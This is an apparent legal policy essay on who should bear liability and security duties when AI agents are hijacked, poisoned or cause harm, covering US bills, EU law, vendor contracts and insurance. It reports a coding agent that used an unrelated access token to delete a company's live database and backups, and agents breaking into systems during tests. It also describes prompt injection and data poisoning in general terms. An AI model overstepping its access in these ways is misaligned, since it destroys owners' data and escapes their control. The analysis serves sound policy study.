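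Stanciuc reports that Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, which directly addresses the gap Weil describes. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Because liability depends on what the agent did, the draft should cover agents that attackers have hijacked or poisoned, as well as agents that break into systems unasked. It doesn't seem to cover the theft of weights, because that is something a human does to the developer.

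As written, the AI LEAD Act has the widest reach. It would classify AI systems as products, and its definition of "design" includes both the selection of training data and "unexpected skills or behaviors" in the system. A victim of data poisoning could therefore argue that the developer chose its data badly, and a victim of prompt injection could argue that the agent was dangerous under foreseeable misuse. A court could also infer a defect from the circumstances of an accident if that kind of accident ordinarily results from a defect. Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at the firm Reed Smith, doubts that this will work well for AI, because a model's results vary so much with its training data, safeguards and prompts that it is hard to call any outcome ordinary. She also expects the bill not to pass in its current form.

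The bill's wording is a bigger problem for break-ins during tests. Its strict liability route and its design claim both concern the state of the product "at the time of sale or distribution", but a developer may not yet have sold or distributed a model that it is still testing. A company harmed by the break-in may also be unable to sue. The bill's findings mention harm to businesses, and it defines a claimant as any person, including a company, but the section that creates the right to sue gives it only to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. In American statutes, an "individual" is normally a human being. Hugging Face might therefore have no claim, even though the bill expressly covers financial injury. Harm from a stolen model would also be difficult to bring under the bill, because the developer never distributed the model to the thief.

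The Future of Life Institute's bill would make cases easiest to win, but it covers very few. It applies when a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Any of the four failures could in principle cause harm on that scale. Because the developer would be liable for all catastrophic harm "caused by its model", the bill might also cover harm done by a stolen copy, which none of the other proposals clearly does. But the break-ins at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's exercises came nowhere near the required harm. The computing limit will also miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to train equally capable ones with less computing. For smaller harms, the institute has a companion bill that treats the developer as the manufacturer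 of its model and lets courts divide the cost according to each company's contribution (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

### Europe's AI Liability Directive

The European Union came closer than the United States to adopting a special liability law for AI, but then abandoned the attempt. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability on the operators of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission proposed a milder AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Claimants would still have had to prove fault under national law, but the directive would have made that easier.

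First, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage. The claimant would have needed a plausible case and to have tried to get the evidence from the company first. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care, unless it could prove otherwise.

Second, the directive would have created a presumption about causation. A business that lost its records to a hijacked agent would have had to prove that the developer broke a rule meant to prevent such damage, that the breach probably influenced the agent's behaviour, and that this behaviour caused the loss. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the behaviour, which is the hardest link to prove, and the developer could have tried to rebut this. For systems not classed as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only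 if the court found that link excessively difficult to prove.

These rules would have helped companies as well as individuals, whereas the Product Liability Directive helps only individuals. They would not have closed the gap Weil describes, because a developer that had taken reasonable care would still not have been liable. The disclosure rule would not have covered the many email and coding agents that are not high-risk. Claimants could have recovered purely financial losses only where national law already allowed it.

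In February 2025 the European Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected strongly. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive were enough. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Individuals still have much of what it would have given them, because the Product Liability Directive has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. But a company attacked by someone else's AI agent has to rely on national law and prove its case without those rules.

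### Objections and replies

Small developers worry that a single lawsuit could ruin them. The Future of Life Institute's bill addresses this worry by exempting startups, universities and everyone else who does not train or control a frontier model. The AI LEAD Act has no such exemption. It defines an AI system so broadly that a hobbyist's statistical forecasting tool might qualify. It also defines a "developer" as anyone who designs, codes, produces or owns an AI system.

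Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a more serious complaint. They cannot monitor or recall copies, and users can strip out the safeguards. The AI LEAD Act's defence for substantial modifications may not help them, because it covers only changes that the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate, and people who publish weights generally expect others to modify them. According to 葉, more than seventy companies, including Google and Microsoft, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defence and transparency. Supporters of liability can reply that developers should take more care before a release because no one can undo it. The Future of Life Institute would limit the developer's liability to reasonably foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after release. That is a sensible compromise for catastrophes,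 but it does not address smaller losses.

Insurance is a weak point of this approach. Insurers need data on past losses to set a price, and there is little for AI agents. If no one will sell cover, strict liability could bankrupt a small company and leave its victims unpaid. Weil would require developers to carry insurance, partly because an insurer that has to pay for accidents will insist on precautions. Nuclear power is a partly encouraging precedent. Since 1957, American law has required reactor operators to arrange cover and has limited the industry's total liability, so the public may have to bear the costs of an accident that exceeds the limit. A similar cap for AI would make the risk insurable but would weaken the incentive that strict liability is supposed to create.

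Critics also fear that developers and deployers will both be liable for the same harm. The victim would not be paid twice, but both companies may buy insurance and hire lawyers for one accident. The AI LEAD Act deals with this quite well. A court would dismiss the claim against the deployer if the developer was also being sued and could pay, unless the deployer had modified or deliberately misused the system. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would pay instead and could try to recover the money later. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit the developer's liability. Yao would rather divide responsibility by examining the log of the user's requests and the agent's actions to find where the agent departed from its instructions. That seems fairer in the Davos case, where the user and agent interacted, than in a break-in, where the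 victim never dealt with either company.

The objection with the most political weight in Washington is competition with China. According to Roll Call, at the Senate hearing where Paul Ohm recommended strict liability, Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both stressed that the United States must not fall behind. Liability would raise American developers' costs. But it applies to harm rather than research, and a foreign developer that sells in the United States would face the same rules. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an American agent who can receive lawsuits. If a Chinese developer still could not be brought before an American court, the American business using its model would be liable instead, and would therefore have a reason to choose a domestic supplier.

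## The case for security duties set in advance

Every liability rule, strict or not, depends on a victim who notices the harm, traces it to a company and sues. A firm whose email agent forwards customer files to a stranger may never find out. Compensation also can't make leaked medical records private again. People who favour security duties set in advance therefore want the law to require protection before a system goes on sale, and to let officials penalise a company that neglects it even if no one has suffered a loss.

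In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell explained that rules set in advance work better than lawsuits when companies could not pay for the harm they might cause, or when victims would often fail to sue. Lawsuits work better when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, because each company can then pick the cheapest precaution. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 million a year and prevents $5 million of expected harm to outsiders. If victims recover only 30% of their losses, the developer expects to pay $1.5 million a year without the safeguard, so it saves money by leaving out a safeguard that is plainly worth having. Strict liability would raise the 30% somewhat, but a rule requiring the safeguard would also protect victims who never learn what happened and so cannot sue.

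Such a rule works only if officials know which safeguard to require, and with AI they often don't. No one has a complete fix for prompt injection or a reliable test for backdoors. Legislators have therefore written broad duties and left the details to technical standards, which engineers were supposed to supply later.

Even a broad duty can help a victim in court. In many American states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence or as evidence of it. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. The victim then has less need to prove what reasonable care means for an AI agent.

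### What the AI Act requires

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 15*, the provider of a high-risk system must give it an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain that level throughout the system's life. The system must withstand outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against weaknesses peculiar to AI:

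- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-made components that the provider uses in training
- inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data
- "model flaws", which the article does not define

The provider has to detect and respond to these attacks as well as prevent them, which matters when a backdoor passes every test before release. The article very probably covers prompt injection, though it does not name it, because a hidden instruction is an input designed to make the model err, and the person who plants it is an outsider changing what the system does.

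A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways, which the European Commission's draft guidelines cover separately. It can be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or it can serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the areas on that list as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. A company cannot take its system off the list by adding a human reviewer.

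*Article 55* of the EU AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They must also provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, which mainly means preventing theft of the weights. Under *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage of the Act, developers should test the model particularly before its first release, and the security duty is the same when the model is part of another product.

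Article 55 gives an ordinary victim of prompt injection limited protection because the tests it requires are for finding systemic risks, which the Act defines as risks with a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. A weakness in a model that thousands of firms use might qualify, but a hidden instruction that empties one firm's mailbox does not.

Developers can show they comply with Article 55 by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter has ten commitments. Broadly, a developer writes a framework for managing risk, examines each model for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or loss of human control, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and protects the model accordingly. It then reports to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google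 signed the code, and Meta refused.

The commitments themselves need interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers only one of them, Commitment 8, which requires a developer to decide who inside the company oversees, owns, monitors and checks each systemic risk. A record of these decisions could help investigators after an accident by showing whose job it was to prevent it, but the commitment doesn't specify how secure the model has to be.

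The Commission has had the power to fine developers for violating these duties since August 2026. By late November it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), and no victim had to sue first.

### Robustness and cybersecurity

Nolte and colleagues found that the key terms of Article 15 are hard to apply. The article puts accidental causes of failure under "robustness" and deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity", whereas the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 puts both under cybersecurity. Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults but only "resilient" against attackers. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this may be because a provider has more control over accidents than over the behaviour of criminals.

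That explanation doesn't fit language models well. Suppose a recruitment agent, which is high-risk, reads two applications. One applicant has hidden a line telling the agent to forward the other candidates' files, and it does. The other has innocently written "please pass this on to everyone on your team", and the agent sends her salary history to forty people. Both failures happen because the model can't reliably separate instructions from data. Yet the provider apparently owes more protection against the innocent sentence than against the malicious one.

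Engineers will have a different problem, because they mostly test models and the law applies to systems. A system also includes databases, network connections, and input and output filters. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring the provider to assess each component and then combine the results. This is sensible for prompt injection, because much of the best protection comes from limits outside the model on what the agent may do.

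They also propose a test that counts a vulnerability as AI-specific if replacing the model with fixed rules written by humans would remove it. A mail filter with fixed rules would ignore a hidden instruction, so prompt injection is AI-specific. An unpatched mail server would remain just as vulnerable, so that flaw is an ordinary cybersecurity problem.

The Act allows an acceptable "residual risk", and a provider may take into account the state of the art and the purpose of the system. A successful attack therefore does not prove that the provider broke the law. To fine the provider, an official has to argue about which precautions were appropriate, much as a lawyer in a negligence case argues about which were reasonable. But the official can start before anyone is hurt, and can demand the provider's files without first filing a lawsuit.

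### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers far more products than Article 15. It applies to almost any hardware or software on the EU market that can connect to a device or network, whatever its purpose. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must assess the risks of each new product and meet essential requirements. The product must go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. It must keep out unauthorised users, protect data from tampering, offer attackers few ways in, and limit the damage from a successful attack. After the sale, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities promptly and supply security updates, normally for at least five years.

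These requirements suit ordinary bugs better than they suit AI. Prompt injection is a known, exploitable vulnerability that nobody can patch. Read literally, the first requirement would keep every agent that reads email from strangers off the market. Regulators are unlikely to go that far, because the requirements apply only "where applicable" and in light of the manufacturer's risk assessment. They are more likely to rely on the requirement to limit damage, which for an email agent would mean restricting what it can send, delete or pay for.

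The requirements fit an agent that breaks into other companies' systems even less well. The most relevant one is that a product should minimise harm to the availability of services on other devices and networks. That covers an agent that takes a website offline, but not one that copies the website's customer database.

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act is meant to save makers of products that also fall under the AI Act from doing the same work twice. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 demands. That includes protection against data poisoning, so a manufacturer can't use Article 12 to ignore it. Article 12 doesn't cover accuracy and robustness, so the recruitment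 agent's maker could use it for the hidden instruction but not for the innocent one.

### The American versions

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, defined as the risk of a single incident causing more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the statute sets no minimum level of security, so a developer that publishes a modest plan and follows it complies.

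The Great American AI Act would apply a similar scheme nationally. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, who later wrote the CLAIM Act, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. The draft's main addition to the Californian model, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains, is a twice-yearly audit. Large developers would have to hire auditors licensed by a centre in the Commerce Department, who would judge whether the developers' frameworks were adequate. The auditors could refer violations to federal and state attorneys general, and would have to if a catastrophe was imminent.

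The auditors would make a difference because someone outside the company would judge whether its plan was good enough. The Secretary of Commerce could also set minimum quality standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)*. The centre would need many more staff for this work, and the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre, compared with its present $15 million. But the audits would focus on catastrophes, so a company that loses a mailbox to a hijacked agent would benefit only from any general improvement they caused.

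### Which agents escape

Most office assistants and coding agents are not high-risk under the AI Act, because answering email and writing code are not on the Annex III list. The list mostly reflects how a decision might affect someone's rights or safety, not how much damage a hijacked system could do. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts agents by the likely consequences of failure. It puts deploying code, recruitment and managing financial accounts in the same "high" tier, because failures there are serious but recoverable. Of these, only recruitment is clearly on the Annex III list.

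Customers can also change a system's status by how they use it. DLA Piper (2026), discussing tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, argues that the user, not the company that supplies the general-purpose AI, defines the purpose of such a tool. A small recruitment firm that uses a general assistant to rank applicants may therefore become the "provider" of a high-risk system and owe the duties in Article 15 for a model it cannot inspect. The AI Act requires the original supplier to help with documents and technical access. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, keeps an exception for suppliers that have clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the supplier's terms may be enough to leave the firm without that help.

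The Cyber Resilience Act closes part of this gap. Mishcon de Reya concludes that most AI agents fall within it, which is right for software that customers install, including many coding agents. But the Act covers online processing only as part of a product, when the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it to work, so a service that customers reach only through a web browser is largely outside the Act.

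Legislators left such services to NIS2, the EU's directive on network security, which governs organisations in listed sectors, including energy, transport, banking, health, water and digital infrastructure. Cloud computing counts as digital infrastructure. The directive usually covers only medium-sized or larger organisations, meaning those with 50 or more employees, or with turnover and a balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. These organisations must manage the risks to their systems, handle incidents and check their suppliers' security. Most national legislatures missed the October 2024 deadline for turning the directive into national law.

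Suppose a company with 80 employees sells small businesses an email agent that runs entirely in the browser. The agent reads the inbox, writes replies and sends them, and it uses a large developer's model. If the law stays as it is and the American draft passes, the companies will owe the following by the end of 2027:

| Law | Seller of the agent | Developer of the model inside it |
|---|---|---|
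| AI Act, Article 15 | Nothing, unless the agent has a listed use such as screening job applicants | Nothing directly |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Nothing | Testing, risk reduction and "adequate" cybersecurity, if the model has systemic risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Nothing for the browser version | Usually nothing for a model it offers only online |
| NIS2 | Security measures, if it counts as a cloud provider | Security measures, if it counts as a cloud provider |
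| GDPR, Article 32 | Appropriate security for personal data | Appropriate security for personal data, if it handles the emails |
| SB 53 | Nothing | A published framework for catastrophic risks, if it is large enough |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Nothing | A published framework and outside audits, if it is large enough |

The seller must also make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, but that is a transparency duty, not a security one. Whether NIS2 applies is uncertain, because it defines cloud computing as a scalable pool of shared computing resources, which sounds more like a hosting company than an email tool. If the seller had 20 employees and modest turnover, NIS2 would almost certainly not apply.

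The only security duty that clearly applies to the seller therefore comes from the GDPR, which is limited to personal data. If the seller released a phone app for the agent, the Cyber Resilience Act would cover the app and the seller's own servers behind it, even though the risk of prompt injection would be the same. This difference in coverage is hard to defend as policy, and it arises because legislators designed the Act mainly for devices and downloaded software.

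Some of the seller's customers can fill the gap by contract. NIS2 requires a hospital to check its suppliers, and DORA, the EU regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, requires the same of a bank. Both can refuse to buy an agent without decent safeguards, but a florist has no duty to check suppliers and lacks the bargaining power to demand safeguards.

### Duplication and the Digital Omnibus

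Many companies object that Europe already has too many security rules. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years, partly because EU digital rules overlapped. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause the month before.

A bank that builds an agent to assess loan applications has to secure it under DORA because it is a bank, under the GDPR because the applications contain personal data, and under Article 15 of the AI Act because credit scoring is high-risk. If the bank also gives customers an app, it may have to check whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies. Each statute has its own terms, documents and supervisors, and the paperwork does not necessarily make the agent harder to hijack.

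But duplication is a problem for companies in regulated sectors, like the bank. The seller of the email agent is outside those sectors, and people who deal with companies like it face gaps in the rules. Removing a duplicate form from the bank's file would not protect the florist.

The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament approved in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, less than a week before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The adopted text moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so as of December 2026 Article 15 does not yet bind anyone.

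Some of the amendments deal with duplication. Industrial machinery moves out of the AI Act's main regime, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation by August 2028. The Commission can exempt other products from individual AI Act requirements where sector rules protect people just as well. The Omnibus also copies the shortcut in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act into the AI Act to make it easier for companies to find, without changing its effect.

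The legislators did not accept that the AI Act and ordinary product law generally duplicate each other. In the preamble to the Omnibus, they say the AI Act complements product law by covering risks peculiar to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties". This seems right for prompt injection and data poisoning, since a manufacturer could follow older product rules carefully without considering either.

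The delay also happened because technical standards and official guidance were late. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies, but without one it has to decide for itself what "appropriate" security is. Nolte and colleagues note that the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the AI Act standards by 30 April 2025. In June 2026 the law firm Mishcon de Reya found that the key standards for both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act were still drafts, and that the available drafts did not fully address agents. According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, the Commission also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and later published only a draft for consultation.

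In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only give the EU more time. Uuk reports that civil society groups, by contrast, have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement. Both sides can reasonably be unhappy, because the Omnibus postpones the security duties without making them much clearer or extending them to the office agents they don't currently cover.

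The Omnibus also exempts many existing systems. A high-risk system already on the market before the new start date needs to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A provider could therefore rush a product out in November 2027 and keep selling it without complying. Most AI products change too often for this to work for long, but it is still unclear whether switching to a newer model counts as a significant design change. If it does, some providers may delay upgrades that would make their systems safer.

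The Omnibus strengthens enforcement in one respect. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can demand information, carry out inspections and impose fines. It can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply with an order. But national authorities still supervise the email agent in the example, because its seller uses someone else's model.

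### Overriding state law

In the United States, the argument about duplication is mainly about state laws. Developers don't want fifty different rulebooks, and federal lawmakers and officials have tried several times to prevent that. One attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed multiyear ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

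Under the Great American AI Act, developers would accept federal duties. In exchange, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for a period of three years. DLA Piper expects this to affect the laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois. Of the three, only the Illinois law requires outside audits. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the change would turn those laws into national standards that state attorneys general would help enforce. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

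The draft defines development as what a developer does before it deploys a model, so states could still regulate an email agent once it was in use. Victims could also still sue under the common law and product liability law. But a state probably could not require developers to cut their test networks off from the internet, the rule that would have helped most in the break-ins of 2026. The draft would also override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Those summaries are one of the few ways outsiders can find out where a poisoned document might have come from.

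The federal framework and audit duties would expire after three years, like the ban on state laws. Congress could then renew the ban without the duties.

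## The case that the business using the AI should bear the risk

A shop that installs an email agent decides whether the agent may only draft replies or may also send them, pay invoices and delete files. It also decides which mailboxes the agent can read and whether an employee checks the results. The model's developer makes none of these choices and usually doesn't know about them. Developers therefore argue that the business should bear most of the risk, because it can prevent most of the harm cheaply. The best-known form of this idea comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that accident losses should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider".

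Suppose a business uses a developer's AI agent, and each year there is a 2% chance that someone hijacks the agent and causes a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $40,000 a year. Having an employee approve every payment, deletion and outgoing file would cost $15,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.2%, which would reduce the expected loss to $4,000. The business would therefore spend $15,000 to avoid $36,000 in expected losses. The developer could not sensibly require this step of every customer, because a business whose agent only sorts mail doesn't need it.

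Cloud computing companies have divided security this way for years and call it "shared responsibility". The cloud provider secures the buildings, machines and underlying software, and the customer secures what it puts on them, including its access settings. In 2019 a hacker exploited a misconfigured firewall at the bank Capital One and copied data about roughly 100 million Americans from Amazon's cloud. The bank's customers sued both companies, but Capital One paid the $80 million regulatory penalty and the $190 million settlement.

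In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the agent, from Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud account in a file unrelated to its task and used the token to delete the storage volume holding the database. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the recent backups, according to *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026), and the newest surviving copy was three months old. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and only PocketOS and its cloud provider could have narrowed those permissions.

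The comparison with cloud computing works well for permissions but less well for the model. A cloud customer that sets its permissions correctly can expect them to work the same way every time, but an AI agent can do harm while staying within its permissions. For example, an agent allowed to email files to customers can also email them to a thief.

### Who gave the instruction

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson offered part of a legal theory for this position at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that he objected to describing agents as actors that "break loose". He compared them to ordinary tools, which nobody blames for carrying out an order, and said that audit trails from supposedly uncontrolled systems had shown them following people's instructions. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan concludes that businesses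 will need logs of who authorised each task, with what permissions and limits. Keeping such logs may be good practice, but a conference remark doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

In 2024 the FTC obtained an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented, and the agency later set the order aside. It found that the complaint did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive material itself or had reason to know that its users would break the law (Holland & Knight, 2026). A company that sells a general tool can therefore expect some protection from FTC action when a customer misuses it.

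But Ferguson's principle doesn't always favour developers. Hennis notes that Reuters understood Ferguson to mean the developers who instruct agents, and in the break-ins of 2026 the developers had set the tasks. The principle is also unhelpful for prompt injection, where the log contains two instructions, such as the owner's request to deal with the day's email and an attacker's command hidden in one of the messages. If liability follows the instruction that caused the harm, it falls on the attacker, whom the victim usually can't find.

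The security expert Bruce Schneier has a better argument, because it doesn't depend on who typed what. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. One of his examples is Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's statements as for the rest of its website. Schneier warns that if businesses could escape liability by replacing employees with software, they would have a reason to do so even where the software was worse.

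This is a strong argument for holding the deployer liable, but a weaker one for excusing the developer, since a company can be liable for its employee's mistake while a supplier is also liable for faulty equipment that contributed to it. The passenger also had a contract with Air Canada and relied on its website, whereas if a hijacked agent deletes a stranger's files, the stranger has not relied on anyone.

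Hennis thinks European law reaches the same result as Ferguson, with liability following control. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and to assign competent people to oversee the system. But most office agents are not high-risk, and these duties of care don't determine who pays compensation. The Product Liability Directive makes the manufacturer pay for defects, and a deployer counts as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the product and then puts it into service or makes it available. Choosing permissions carelessly probably isn't a substantial modification. On compensation, then, European law points more towards the manufacturer than Hennis suggests.

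### What the contract says

Developers can write this argument into their terms without waiting for courts or legislators to accept it. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, customers decide what "access, authority, and instructions" to give its agents and are "responsible for actions they take". Customers must also supply oversight suited to the task, set limits and review what the agents do. For features still in preview, OpenAI does not warrant that a customer's content will be secure.

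OpenAI's main contract for businesses governs who pays. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI promises that its services will work materially as the documentation describes and otherwise supplies them "as is". It also disclaims responsibility for third-party content, including security failures that such content causes, and a hidden instruction in a stranger's email fits that description quite well.

The contract also contains indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs and damages. OpenAI will indemnify customers against claims that its services infringe intellectual property rights such as copyright, but it makes no similar promise for security failures. Customers must indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to any application they build on the service.

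These indemnities are exempt from the liability cap, which otherwise limits each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI therefore accepts unlimited liability for some copyright claims but not for a hijacked agent. One reason for the difference is that OpenAI chose the training data, while the customer chose the agent's permissions. By the same reasoning, a developer should accept liability for a poisoned model, because the customer did not choose its training data either.

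A wholesaler that pays $50,000 a year can see what these terms mean when an attacker hijacks its agent and causes a $2 million loss:

| Part of the loss | Amount | What the wholesaler can recover from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating the attack and restoring records | $900,000 | At most $50,000 |
| Profit lost while the business was closed | $600,000 | Normally nothing, because the contract excludes lost profits |
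| Compensation to customers whose files leaked | $500,000 | Nothing beyond the same $50,000 |

The wholesaler can recover at most $50,000, and only if it proves in arbitration that the developer broke the contract. If the documentation warned that agents sometimes follow hidden instructions, the service worked as described and the wholesaler may get nothing. It therefore bears between 97.5% and 100% of the loss. If OpenAI had failed to follow its own security measures, the exclusion of lost profits would no longer apply, but the cap still would. Only gross negligence or wilful misconduct would lift the cap for a claim like this. A customer that had joined three months earlier and paid $12,500 could recover at most that amount.

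The terms have not become more generous since. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-generated summary on a site that tracks such documents, lists the same cap and compulsory arbitration, and ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) reproduces the exclusion of indirect losses from the version of 11 May 2026. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher limit, but a small one generally has to accept the standard terms. Courts in some countries offer help, such as in Germany, where judges often strike down liability limits in standard terms even between businesses.

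Developers have a reasonable argument for the cap. If they had to cover the whole loss, they would add it to the price. A customer with the approval step has an expected loss of $4,000, so its fair price would be $54,000, while a customer without the step should pay $90,000. But a developer can't easily tell which customers check their agents' work. If half of them do, it would have to charge everyone about $72,000, and careful businesses would subsidise careless ones. A cap avoids this and gives customers a reason to prevent losses.

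The cap binds only the parties who agreed to it. One of the wholesaler's customers could still sue the developer in negligence for the full value of its leaked files, unless the economic loss rule barred the claim. Individuals in Europe have further protection because the Product Liability Directive forbids manufacturers from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people.

Even if the outsider wins, the developer might pay very little. Since the claim concerns the wholesaler's application, the developer could demand that the wholesaler reimburse it, with no cap on the amount. The wholesaler could contest that demand, because American courts often refuse to apply an indemnity to a company's own negligence unless the wording is explicit. If the wholesaler has gone bankrupt, its promise to reimburse the developer is worth little.

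### Which insurance policy pays

Insurance could make liability bearable for businesses that deploy AI. An insurer can spread a $2 million loss over thousands of customers and charge less to those that limit what their AI agents can do. But insurers disagree about which type of policy should cover AI, or whether any should.

Most businesses hold general liability insurance, which covers injury to other people and damage to their property. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts much of the standard wording for American policies, released its first exclusions for generative AI, which insurers can choose to add. Salangsang reports that the main one removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that AI causes. Large insurers have also sought regulators' approval for AI exclusions in policies that cover directors and professional errors, and some of these would exclude any claim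 that results from using AI.

Cyber insurers have moved in the opposite direction. Leading ones now sell endorsements (policy amendments) confirming that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure under the policy. In Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), QBE's head of cyber insurance calls AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". The broker Marsh says insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies.

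That wording usually assumes that someone broke in. A hijacked agent uses access that its owner gave it, so the insurer can argue that no unauthorised access took place. The policyholder might reply that the person who hid the instruction was unauthorised. The PocketOS deletion is an even harder case because there was no attacker. Claims Journal reports that when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may classify it as a non-cyber event.

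Courts have dealt with a similar argument about employees who fell for fraudulent emails. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that a computer fraud policy did not cover the oil company Apache, whose staff sent about $7 million to criminals posing as a supplier. The judges thought the email was only incidental to payments that employees had authorised. Two years later another appeals court made an insurer cover Medidata, a software company whose staff wired $4.8 million after receiving emails disguised as messages from its president. A hijacked agent seems closer to the Medidata case, because the attacker's text goes straight into a computer system and no employee approves the result. But the outcome will depend on the wording of each policy.

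Even if a business shows that its policy covers the loss, the payout may be small. In Salangsang's example, a policy with a $5 million limit pays only $500,000 for AI claims. If the wholesaler had that policy, it would get $500,000 from the insurer and at most $50,000 from the developer, and would bear the remaining $1.45 million or more itself. The insurer could try to recover its payment from a negligent third party, but an insurer that sues in its customer's place is normally bound by the customer's contract, including the cap.

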